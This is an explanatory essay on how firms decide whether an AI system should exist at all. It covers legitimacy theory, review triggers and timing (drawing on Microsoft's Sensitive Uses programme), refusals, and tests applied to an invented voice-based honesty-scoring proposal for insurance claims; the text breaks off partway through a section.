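# Corporate review of whether an AI system should exist: how go or no-go decisions are made, and when they stop a project

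## What a legitimacy review asks

A legitimacy review is a formal step in which a firm considers whether a proposed AI system should exist, and it can end in refusal. Some firms hold the review before they build the system, others before they release or sell it. Reviewers ask whether a machine should do the job at all, while the firm's other testing measures how well the system does it.

Face analysis shows the difference. Software that detects faces has often failed on Black people, and Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, tied the failure to unrepresentative training data. A vendor can fix this by collecting more photographs and retraining until the error rates match across groups. But if the buyer wants to pick out people at political protests, the repaired tool does this equally well for everybody, and anyone who objected to the tracking of protesters has,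 if anything, more to object to. Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, used face recognition and women of colour to make the same point, that success against bias can have perverse consequences.

### Why the question comes before fairness

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) use "legitimacy" for the moral question of whether anyone can justify using an automated system at all for a given purpose, however accurate or even-handed it may be. The answer therefore depends on the purpose and the people affected, not only on the software. The same face-matching code might be fine for unlocking its owner's phone but indefensible for tracking a crowd.

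They want this question answered before any question about fairness between groups. They think arguing over fair shares inside a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst makes the institution look respectable. They also worry that critics who object to a system as such often attack its group disparities instead, because that argument is easier to win. Firms then equalise the numbers, which they find fairly easy, without addressing the original objection.

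One of the three, Narayanan, has since pushed the point harder in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), which returns to COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and a decade of research on that gap followed. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no gap. Courts would still be jailing people to pre-empt crimes they had not committed, and whether a state may do that is an old dispute that has nothing to do with racial error rates. Narayanan takes no side in that dispute here, but argues that the fairness debate crowded it out and that companies welcomed this because technical adjustments threatened them less than calls for reform. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*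 (2019) described the same split between "bias-fixers", who included most of Big Tech, and "bias-blockers", who held that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions.

Governments need legitimacy because they answer to voters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that private firms need it too, because a firm that makes decisions about people exercises power over them. The more power it has, the more those people must see its use of that power as rightful. Otherwise they resist, notably through law, as ride-sharing companies discovered. Competitors may also take advantage of a firm's lack of legitimacy. When Apple made it harder for Facebook to track iPhone users, Facebook lost revenue and the public sided with Apple, arguably because Facebook's business model relied on covert data collection and had already lost legitimacy.

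The argument is weaker when the stakes are lower. Few people would demand a moral justification for the statistical models that banks use to spot card fraud. In the United States, a cardholder's liability is limited to $50 under certain conditions, so the bank bears most of the cost of errors.

### Three kinds of automation, three doubts

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject a common defence of automated decisions, which compares them to human minds that are also opaque and biased. Decisions on hiring, credit and admissions rarely rest with one person. Organisations make them, under rules and procedures meant to prevent arbitrary treatment. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, so that two identical applicants get different answers, or because it is consistent but groundless, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Software is good at fixing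 inconsistency. Whether it also fixes groundlessness depends on what the firm is automating, and the authors distinguish three cases.

A firm may **code existing rules**, as when an agency turns its benefits policy into software. The doubt is whether the software applies the policy faithfully. Programmers make mistakes, and where the policy is vague they fill the gaps themselves, which makes them policymakers, though nobody appointed them. Flawed software led to hundreds of British postmasters being convicted of theft or fraud. Coding the rules also removes discretion. One American system for allocating home carers had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated. A human official could have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no way to account for it.

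Or the firm may **imitate human judgement** by training a model on past decisions, such as the grades that teachers gave to essays. Such a model reproduces the prejudices of the people it copies and makes those prejudices look objective. It may also reach the same answers by a different method. An essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary can agree with teachers most of the time even though it cannot assess whether an argument is coherent.

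The most ambitious kind **learns rules from data**. The firm picks an outcome to predict, lets an algorithm find whatever predicts it, and bases decisions on the predictions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this predictive optimisation. It can offer reasons for decisions, since each criterion is chosen because it predicts the outcome. The doubt is then about whether the outcome, or "target", is the right one. Police departments want to reduce crime, but their data is on arrests, which partly reflect where officers chose to look. A well-known health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. This is usually described as a bad proxy, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise the possibility that the health system simply wanted to cut costs. If so, the target was accurate and the problem was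 the goal, which better modelling would not have fixed.

Prediction has limits even with a good target. The authors say typical deployed models have an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is a coin toss). They say there is no easy answer to whether that is enough to justify investigating a family for child abuse, and they offer no threshold. They also worry about accurate criteria that a person cannot change, such as country of birth, or did not cause, such as a death in the family.

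The decision maker must justify consequential uses of an AI system by explaining how the system's target relates to goals that everyone affected could accept, validating the deployed system's accuracy, and giving people some recourse. Firms could often do this, but they are reluctant because appeals and human reviewers cost money, and saving money was usually the reason to automate.

### The charge of confusion

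Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that most of this literature, including the chapter, answers the wrong question. They think legitimacy concerns what entitles one party to hold power over another in a society of free and equal people.

They see writers misunderstanding legitimacy in two ways. Some confuse what is justified with what the public accepts, but the public can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Automated systems make such errors more likely because they are opaque, look objective, and become so much a part of daily life that people stop questioning them. Other writers substitute fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise for legitimacy. Those qualities bear on how someone uses power or what they use it for, but don't settle who should have it. For example,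 even if you are a far better investor than your friend and mean well, that doesn't give you the right to run your friend's finances.

The criticism is partly right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define legitimacy morally, but their argument for why firms need it relies on perception, and their demands about targets, accuracy and recourse all concern how a system works and what it does. A reviewer can still use those demands, because a system with a bad purpose or no working appeals process should be refused whoever runs it. But Stone and Mittelstadt show that passing those tests does not entitle anyone to run the system.

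What would? They examine three candidates from political philosophy.

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent, the natural standard of legitimacy for private dealings, might be enough for low-stakes uses but fails for the rest. Consent must be informed and voluntary to count. People often do not know that a system is being used to assess them, and many could not understand how it works if they did. They also cannot easily go elsewhere when every lender or every nearby school uses one. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so a consent standard would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems.

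Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for constitutional basics, but the choices inside an automated system are much more detailed. For example, reasonable people will disagree about how many people who would never have reoffended a court may detain to prevent one crime, and public reason will not settle that disagreement.

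Democratic authorisation fares best. It requires that each person has equal influence over who gets the power and within what limits, but not that everyone agrees. Citizens do not need to vote on model design either. Legislatures already authorise insurers to set premiums within legal bounds, and Stone and Mittelstadt would extend that arrangement to automated systems. They admit that real democracies fall short of equal influence, so the legitimacy these democracies confer is a matter of degree.

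### What a firm can judge about itself

A firm cannot grant itself any of the three, but this limits an internal review less than it seems to, because Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the law already grants, such as pricing insurance or screening job applicants, need no fresh authorisation. They worry about new power, which arises when automation brings in a new party or changes what an existing decision maker can do. COMPAS did both. Its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention, and judges gained a score they could rely on without being able to see how it was produced.

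A firm can find out whether its customer already holds the power in question, whether the product would shift some of that power to the firm, and whether the people affected could realistically decline. It can also examine the purpose, the evidence that the system works, and the process for appeals.

A company cannot give itself a mandate through its own review process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues this about Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Good procedure can justify how a platform moderates speech, but not why the platform should hold such power over public speech in the first place. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, which is the usage Stone and Mittelstadt criticise, but the two accounts agree on this point.

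An internal review can establish that a system is illegitimate, but it cannot make one legitimate. A "go" means only that the reviewers found no sufficient reason to refuse, and firms should avoid advertising it as more. A firm needs no mandate from anyone to refuse a system. Stone and Mittelstadt think that in many cases it is a mistake to look for a way to justify a system, and that the right course is to abolish it.

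### Neighbouring checks

Quality testing overlaps with legitimacy in one respect, since a system that does not work gives no reason for subjecting people to it. The usual checks can miss that a system does not work. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score sharply. Such a tool could treat every group alike and still score candidates almost at random. A tool that works may still fail a legitimacy review for other reasons. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly under a rule that claimants have no meaningful way to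 challenge.

A compliance review determines whether the firm can legally do something. In the United States, the law often requires government decisions to have a rational basis. Private firms have no such duty, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out, and are often free to decide badly or even at random. A legal opinion that finds no violation therefore leaves much of the question of legitimacy unanswered, more so for a company than for a public agency.

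Today, a legitimacy review is most likely to be confused with the capability thresholds of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most powerful general models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. This resembles a legitimacy review because it can stop a release, but the decision depends on whether the model could cause severe harm and how good the safeguards are. A crude program that sorts asylum seekers by accent would come nowhere near either threshold, but reviewers assessing its legitimacy would still ask why anyone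 was building it.

### From "do not build" to a procedure

The thought that designers might decline to design is older than the current wave of AI. In 2011 Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, complained that research on human-computer interaction produced endless implications for design and hardly ever the implication not to. They proposed asking:

- whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would serve equally well;
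- whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses;
- whether it solves a computable version of the problem in place of the real one.

One of their examples was a plan to map the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors, when a gardener could ask the neighbours instead. Another was a note-taking device for church services, which worshippers feared would disturb their inner stillness. The researchers had built systems themselves and told readers to keep building, but more selectively.

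By January 2020, campaigners wanted moratoria on face recognition, and technology workers were protesting against their employers' contracts under the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt. *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020) raised the question of whether a system should be built at all at the main academic conference on fairness in computing, held that year in Barcelona. According to the event page (ACM FAT*, 2020), it was a 90-minute plenary discussion with academics and speakers from Facebook, Google's Jigsaw unit, OpenAI and Accenture. The organisers wanted frameworks that practitioners could use to reach a refusal and then defend it to their superiors. They also said that the engineer who flags a project typically gets no say, because someone higher up makes the decision.

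In *What I Won't Build*, Tatman (July 2020) told language-technology researchers that asking "should this be built at all" mattered more than narrowing accuracy gaps between groups. Williams, in *Fitting the description*, made that the first question for face recognition and predictive policing. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, still found little research on why organisations decide against building.

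Firms that want to make it routine to ask whether an AI system should exist usually use an ethics board, an impact assessment, a deployment review committee, or some mix of these. An ethics board is a standing group, sometimes with outside members, that considers difficult proposals. An impact assessment is a written account, prepared before the decision, of a system's purpose, the people it affects, and its likely harms and benefits. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, call it an emergent form of accountability, but it can affect the decision only if someone with the power to act on it reads it. A deployment review committee meets when a product is nearly ready and decides whether to release it or approve a particular sale.

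A review can end in a go, conditional approval, deferral or refusal. A go lets the project proceed as proposed. Conditional approval requires stated changes or limits, such as adding a human appeal route or excluding a certain class of customer. Deferral postpones the decision until something changes, such as the evidence or the law. If a deferral doesn't state what would reopen the case, it is hard to tell from indecision. At the Barcelona session, robotics researcher De'Aira Bryant gave a talk titled "When Not to Deploy (Yet)" on face and emotion recognition in schools. The "yet" in the title marks the difference between deferral and refusal.

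The last outcome is a no-go, a decision that the firm will not build, release or sell the system for the proposed use. NIST, the American standards institute, also includes a go or no-go decision in its voluntary risk framework. If a firm decides on a no-go before it builds anything, Chappidi and Singh call the result non-development. If it stops building or using a system it has already started, they call it abandonment, as when Amazon scrapped a biased résumé screener. They treat neither as good or bad in itself, since a firm can also drop a sound and useful system because it runs out of money.

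## Which proposals are reviewed, and when

A review body can refuse only the proposals that reach it. In a large firm, most never do, and most don't need to. A model that predicts when office printers will run out of toner, for example, doesn't need a committee's review. The firm has to identify the few proposals that do, and any it misses will go ahead without anyone asking whether the system should exist.

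A firm can choose which proposals to review by using an inventory of its AI projects, a short questionnaire for each project, and a list of triggers. A trigger is a feature of a proposal that sends it to review, such as an effect on someone's legal status. If a team's answers match a trigger, the proposal goes to reviewers. Otherwise, the team continues under the firm's ordinary rules.

### Inventory and questionnaire

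The inventory lists what the firm is building, buying and running. A project that nobody listed cannot trigger a review. Registration works best when a team must register a project to get something else it needs, such as a computing budget, access to personal data or a release date. If registration is voluntary, the missing projects will tend to be those whose owners expected trouble. Microsoft keeps inventories of its AI models and services. Under the rules in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a team must first "know" its technology, which means identifying the capabilities or uses that call for extra assessment.

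The questionnaire should ask for facts. "Is this project high-risk?" invites the team to answer no, and even an honest team may not know what the term covers. "Will the output affect whether someone gets a job?" has an answer that another person can check. A form for a legitimacy review might ask:

- What decision will the output influence, and who makes that decision today?
- Which people does it affect, and did they ask for it?
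- Could it change anyone's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care or benefits, or their position with the police, courts or immigration authorities?
- Does it identify people, or infer things about them, from their face, voice or behaviour?
- Can it act without a person approving each step?
- Who is the customer, and what else could that customer do with it?
- Has the firm already refused or dropped something similar?

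In Microsoft's reviews of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), employees answer a few fact-based questions, and software then routes them to the requirements that fit their product. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 such products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft says this process helps non-experts understand the initial risks. It has also added quality checks, which are needed because one wrong answer can send a project to the wrong requirements.

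The software produces a list of requirements, so a team mainly learns from this routing how to build and release its product. A legitimacy review also needs a way to send proposals to people who can reject them.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses triggers

Microsoft sends its higher-stakes cases to a programme called Sensitive Uses, which its Office of Responsible AI runs. The programme covers any system whose foreseeable use or misuse could:

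- have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when software prioritises access to health care;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as when a safety alert system fails in a factory;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as when cameras with image-recognition software limit people's freedom to assemble in public.

Because the wording includes "misuse", a team can't avoid review by pointing to its good intentions. A match also doesn't imply wrongdoing. In the factory example, most people would want the safety alerts, but the system is reviewed because someone could get hurt if it fails.

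The health-care trigger has widened. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older version, which applied to uses that might directly result in the denial of a consequential service. The newer wording clearly covers software that ranks patients for treatment, which does not directly deny anyone treatment but may leave the lowest-ranked patient waiting too long.

Under that older procedure, an employee who spotted a match, whether a salesperson or an engineer, reported it through a central tool. The report went to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague trained to connect product teams with the central office, who gathered the facts and looked for past decisions on similar cases. If there was no precedent, or the case needed more expertise, it went to a working group of specialists. The weakness of this procedure is that starting a review depends on one employee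 recognising the problem and choosing to report it. Fact-based questions would reduce that dependence, but Microsoft describes the automatic routing for its generative AI reviews, not for Sensitive Uses.

Companies can settle some cases in advance. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes sensitive uses from restricted uses, on which the company's Office of Responsible AI has already imposed specific limits. When Microsoft wants to deploy another company's AI application, a use in a restricted category cannot proceed. Such a list saves reviewers from repeating the same argument, but it contains only uses that somebody has already thought of, so it cannot replace triggers for review.

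Triggers also become outdated as the technology changes. The three above do not mention autonomy, yet Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork as a Sensitive Use because of its agentic capabilities. Copilot Cowork sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. It is an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks in several steps, using other programs as tools. A firm writing its triggers today should name autonomy. In 2025 Microsoft also started an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance on capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer and assistants that remember earlier conversations.

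Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

Microsoft does not say in its 2026 report how many cases it refused. Its pages on release reviews give submissions by type, and the products in its case studies all went on to some form of release. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the reviews as ending in requirements that often go beyond the company's baseline rules. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft says it has declined to build some applications. The published counts show that people are using the intake system, but they don't show what the reviewers decide or how many projects they turn down.

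### How many cases the triggers miss

In an invented example, a firm considers 2,000 AI proposals in a year, and 40 of them raise a serious question about whether the system should exist. The firm's triggers work fairly well, catching 70% of those 40 and wrongly flagging 10% of the other 1,960.

| | Serious question | No serious question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 28 | 196 | 224 |
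| Not sent | 12 | 1,764 | 1,776 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The reviewers get 224 cases, and seven out of eight are harmless, so they would approve most cases even if they refused every proposal that raised a serious question. People who approve most of what they review may come to expect that the next case will be fine too.

Meanwhile, 12 serious cases go ahead without review. To look for them, the firm can fully review a random sample of the unflagged proposals each year. A 5% sample would be about 89 proposals and would include, on average, 0.6 of the 12. In slightly more than half of all years it would include none, so a manager learns very little from one clean result. The sampling becomes useful when the firm pools several years of results to estimate how many serious cases its triggers miss.

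The firm could widen the triggers to catch more cases. If broader wording caught 90% of the serious cases but wrongly flagged 25% of the rest, the reviewers would get 526 cases and the misses would fall from 12 to 4. The firm would do 302 extra reviews to find 8 more serious cases, or about 38 reviews for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes and how much harm a missed case could do. It might be worthwhile if each case first got a 20-minute reading, but probably not if all 526 got a full hearing.

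A spot check can find misses by reviewing fewer files if it targets the proposals where misses are most likely. Suppose 9 of the 12 misses are among 200 unflagged proposals that use personal data about people outside the firm. If the firm picks its 89 files from those 200, it can expect to find 4 misses, compared with 0.6 in an untargeted check. It should still check a few files from elsewhere, because its guess about where the misses are could be wrong.

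These figures make the process look better than it is, because they are based on the assumptions that reviewers recognise every serious question they see and that all 2,000 proposals are in the inventory.

### Early or late

Reviewers have little to examine at the proposal stage. Nobody has measured error rates, the customer may be hypothetical, and the reviewers are relying on a description from people who want to build the system. Some important facts emerge only in testing. When Microsoft tested Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts speech, it found that the model inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often personality and place of origin. Similarly, Microsoft could ask more than 250 clinicians to assess Copilot Health, its service for answering health questions, only once there was something for them to try.

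By the time a product is ready for release, the reviewers have their facts, but the firm has already spent its money. Sales staff may have promised the product to customers, and an executive may have announced it. Anyone who asks at this stage whether the product should exist will be told that they should have asked a year earlier. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to look for a fix instead. For Phi-4, the fix was an instruction not to infer sensitive attributes, which cut the rate to 0.4%.

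That instruction was a sensible response to an unwanted side effect. But if a firm were building a tool to sort callers by accent, the inference would be the product's purpose, and no such instruction could fix the problem. Reviewers could see that from the first page of the proposal.

The team usually knows a system's purpose and the people it affects from the start. The review body should therefore judge the purpose early and use the later review to check the facts it had to assume. It can make the early approval conditional by stating what evidence the team must bring back before release and which results would reverse the approval.

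Suppose a software firm proposes a tool that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent, so that charities can offer help. The review body approves development on two conditions: landlords must never see the scores, and the tool must predict arrears better than simply checking for one missed payment. Before release, the reviewers find that the tool predicts well but that a chain of landlords has become its main customer. They stop the project because it breaks the first condition, and the team has known since the first meeting that this would happen if landlords got access. Without written conditions, the reviewers would be arguing about whether landlords should see the scores after the firm had already signed a contract with them.

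This argument for reviewing early is based on how people behave once they have invested in something. It cannot be confirmed from Microsoft's record, because the 2026 report does not break down outcomes by stage.

Releasing a product gradually gives reviewers another chance to stop it. Microsoft put Copilot Cowork into an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. A product is easier to withdraw from a few early users than from everyone, though even a small group may soon come to rely on it.

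### Systems that never become a project

Project-based reviews are designed for systems that someone inside the firm proposes for a known use, but much of the AI that firms buy and sell does not originate that way.

A review triggered by the start of an AI project can miss tools that a company buys. A personnel manager may subscribe to a résumé-ranking service, or an existing supplier may add ranking in a software update, without anyone at the company starting an AI project. Job applicants face the same consequences as if the company had built the ranking itself. Microsoft first wrote its internal AI standard in 2019 but added a chapter on deploying other companies' applications only in its latest revision. Its teams must now check whether such an application counts as a sensitive or restricted use, study the supplier's documentation, and record the intended uses and known limitations in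 a registry.

The purchasing department is well placed to catch these tools. It can refuse to pay for software that has no registry entry and write contracts that require suppliers to give notice before they switch on new AI features.

In customer projects, the firm's own staff adapt a general product for one client. Reviewers may have approved the product years ago with quite different clients in mind. A firm can still bring such work into review. Microsoft, for example, trains its salespeople to recognise sensitive uses, and custom systems accounted for roughly 130 of its Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026. Nearly 21% of these were in health care and life sciences and 10% in financial services. But the salesperson who is best placed to report a problem may lose a commission by reporting it. Reviewers can rely less on the salesperson's willingness to report problems if the sales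 system automatically sends them the client's sector and stated purpose.

General-purpose models are harder to screen because the same model can draft a wedding speech or rank asylum claims, and its developer may not know how each customer will use it. If review is triggered whenever foreseeable misuse could affect someone's legal status, every general-purpose model qualifies, so the trigger doesn't help reviewers choose among them.

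Microsoft opened a general-purpose model called MAI-Thinking-1 to public preview in August 2026. When its teams mapped the model's risks, they focused on harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse. Testing for these is reasonable, but it does not establish whether a housing agency should use the model to rank applicants, and Microsoft's reviewers cannot judge that for an agency they do not know about.

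Microsoft tries to control such uses through its contracts and sales rules. Its code of conduct for business customers forbids social scoring, for example, and the company has told its marketing and sales staff not to promote general-purpose products for uses that could fall under the European Union's bans. Development teams also consider "unsupported" uses, which include those Microsoft recommends customers avoid. All of this depends on customers following the rules, and the developer may find out that one hasn't only through monitoring or a complaint.

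A review body can approve a model for release while listing the uses that need a separate decision. When the firm learns of one of these uses, whether from a sales call, a support request or its own product teams, it treats that use as a new proposal. If the firm never learns of a use, the customer must judge whether it is legitimate, and the customer may have no review process.

### When to reopen a decision

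An approval covers the system that the reviewers saw, and teams keep changing systems after approval. When Microsoft agreed to pilot face recognition inside a police customer's prisons, for instance, the customer had to come back before using it more widely. A new version number is a poor guide to whether a change matters. Retraining a model on newer data may alter nothing of moral importance, while adding one recipient to the list of people who get its output may turn a support tool into a surveillance tool. A firm should reopen an approval when:

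- the system gets a new purpose, or affects a new group of people;
- a different kind of customer wants it, or a customer wants to use it in a country with weaker protections;
- the team adds new personal data or starts inferring new things about people;
- a person stops approving each decision, or an agent gains a new tool or permission;
- an incident, a failed test or a run of complaints shows that the approval rested on a mistake;
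- the law changes.

Microsoft reviewed existing systems when the law changed. Before the European Union's first bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, the company surveyed its engineering teams to find systems already on the market that might involve a banned practice. Experts followed up where the answers were unclear. A firm without an inventory of its AI systems would have trouble knowing which teams to survey. Microsoft kept the questions in its workflow tool, so teams working on new systems answer them too.

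Gradual change is easier to miss, because each step can be too small to count as a new purpose or a new customer. An expiry date on approvals helps. If an approval lapses after two years, for example, someone has to describe the system as it is now and request approval again.

Refusals need similar care, because a company can drop an idea and still use it in another product. HireVue sells video interviews that software helps to score, and by early 2021 it had hosted more than 19 million of them. For years the software also assessed applicants' facial movements. HireVue removed this feature in March 2020 and announced the removal the following January, according to SHRM, an American organisation for personnel managers. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that the video no longer added significant value. Its chief executive said the feature was not worth the public concern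 it caused.

HireVue kept the screening product. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue a year earlier, objected that the company would still analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour, with similar risks to privacy and fairness. HireVue answered that it mainly assessed the content of people's answers, and that pauses and tone were small factors it was reviewing for bias.

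HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because it added little value and caused public concern. Neither reason applies clearly to voice analysis. If the problem was that facial analysis added little accuracy, the company could consistently keep everything else. But Merve Hickok, an AI ethics specialist whom SHRM interviewed, thought it just as flawed to assume that intonation or word choice has a credible causal link with success at work. By that reasoning, HireVue should have dropped voice analysis too.

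Hirevue, as the company now spells its name, launched a voice-based AI Interviewer in June 2026 (Hirevue, 2026). A reviewer would still need to find out whether the product only talks to applicants or also scores how they sound.

A refusal should record exactly what was wrong. A better technique does not reopen a case that was refused because its purpose was unacceptable. If the evidence was too weak, stronger evidence should reopen the case, and the refusal should state how much would be enough. Microsoft called one police plan to use face recognition at traffic stops "premature", which implies that the plan could be proposed again but not when.

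The firm should file each refusal by the project's purpose and the people it would affect, since a team can easily rename a project. A team that tries again should return to the same review body, attach the old decision, and explain what has changed. If the change is unrelated to the reason for the refusal, the body can return the proposal without a second hearing.

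## Tests for whether a system should exist

Reviewers need tests that a proposal can fail. The six below start with those that take the least work. Reviewers can judge a system's purpose, and the firm's right to pursue it, from a few pages of description, but they need data to judge whether the system can measure what its developers claim it measures. The tests on alternatives, appeals and repair come last because somebody first has to work out how the system would run day to day.

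This section applies all six tests to one invented proposal. A home insurer takes 10,000 claims a year by telephone. A supplier offers it software that scores each claimant's honesty from their voice. The insurer would delay payment to claimants with low scores while an investigator looked into their claims, and would enter their names in a database of suspected fraudsters that other insurers consult. The supplier says its software works equally well for every accent.

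### Who has to prove what

AI systems are often reviewed with checklists. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues argue that a list of steps to finish before release assumes the system will be released, which they call "deploy by default". They would rather ask whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all. The difference matters most when evidence is missing, because reviewers using a checklist treat the gap as work to finish later, while in a legitimacy review it should count against the proposal.

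Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue for putting the burden of proof on developers. They studied predictive optimisation, the kind of automation that learns its rules from data, in decisions about individual people. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they collected 47 likely examples, and they examined eight closely. The eight include COMPAS, products for hiring, lending and life insurance, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps an American county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Wang and colleagues attribute seven flaws to all eight:

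- an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the data records a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about;
- the people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge;
- nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning;
- adjusting the algorithm can't cure unequal performance between groups;
- a proper appeals process eats into the savings;
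- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can answer these objections, and they provide 27 questions for this purpose.

The evidence for such a general rule is uneven. Wang and colleagues picked their eight cases because they were consequential and well documented, so they can't represent all such systems. Some of the findings are also partial, meaning they rest on research into similar products or on the authors' own analysis. For Velogica, a life-insurance product, all seven findings are partial. Wang and colleagues attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible but leaves the case against Velogica unproven. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they replaced "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that such systems fail on their own terms.

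A firm can put the burden of proof on the developer without accepting the general rule. The developer has the data, test results and engineers, while the people the system will judge usually have none of these.

### Is the purpose acceptable?

Reviewers can begin by asking whether they would object to the system even if it worked perfectly. If they would, the project should end, because improving the system won't remove the objection. A tool for tracking peaceful protesters fails this test. The law already bans some purposes, so reviewers don't need to debate those.

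*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) lists 132 questions for American public agencies that are deciding whether to go ahead with an AI proposal. One is what new problems a tool would create elsewhere if it did a perfect job of improving its target. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues developed the questions between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant suggested questions that agencies ought to discuss, then commented on earlier participants' suggestions. Of the final questions, 52 concern goals and intended use and only 18 concern data and modelling. Several participants said their own agencies had spent more time on data quality and fairness metrics than on goals and intended use.

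One developer described agency leaders who considered using an algorithm before anyone had settled its purpose. They listed various places where one might fit and eventually asked for a model that would find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer thought the leaders saw it as "this cool thing we could do". The model would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

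Reviewers should ask for a written statement of the problem, figures showing that the problem exists, and an account of what will happen to the people the system picks out. If a team can describe the technology but not the problem, the project should stop, at least until the team finds a problem to solve.

Wang and colleagues' 27 questions are little help in judging a system's purpose. Their critique concerns whether a system delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developer promises, and a system with a terrible purpose could deliver all three. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out objections to institutions, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because the people in charge of a single system tend to dismiss them.

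The insurer believes that about 300 of the 10,000 claims it receives each year are false, and honest customers pay for them through their premiums. But the proposal is to score honesty, which is broader than finding false claims. A perfect honesty detector would flag a woman who truthfully reported a burglary but lied about why she had left work early that day. The reviewers let the proposal through on condition that the team rewrites the purpose as finding false claims.

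### Does the firm have a right to this power?

Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish the right to hold power from how well that power is used, and a reviewer can check the right through documents. The team should be able to point to a statute, licence, contract or established practice that lets the firm or its customer make the decision. The reviewers then compare what that source allows with what the system would do. If nobody can name a source for the power, or the system goes well beyond it, the project should stop.

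A project can be authorised on paper when it shouldn't be, so reviewers also need a moral check. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes the Reasonable Endorsement Test, which permits doing something to people only if all of them could reasonably accept the principles behind it. The easiest way to apply the test is to write the principle in plain words and read it as someone affected by the system would. Reasonable people will disagree about many principles, so the test is better at identifying indefensible principles than at choosing between defensible ones.

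How much justification a firm owes depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues expect more from governments than from companies. They also expect more where the consequences are severe, where people have little choice, or where the system imposes a burden, such as detention, rather than offering an opportunity, such as a university place. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements owes hardly any justification. But a private company can leave people with as little choice as a government does. For example, companies run the standardised tests that American universities use for admissions, and applicants usually have no alternative.

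The insurer's policy documents allow it to question claimants and ask for receipts, but they don't mention judging people by their voices. Few claimants could endorse the new principle that an insurer may hold back their money because of how they sound. Although they chose their insurer when they bought the policy, they can't switch to another one for a kitchen fire that has already happened.

The proposal fails this test, so the reviewers could stop. It's worth continuing if the remaining answers are easy to get, because a team that hears only this objection will add a clause to the contract and resubmit.

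### Can anyone measure it?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that a reviewer can weigh a product's benefits against its drawbacks only if the product works. They reviewed 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems and separated those that better engineering might have prevented from those where no system could have performed the task.

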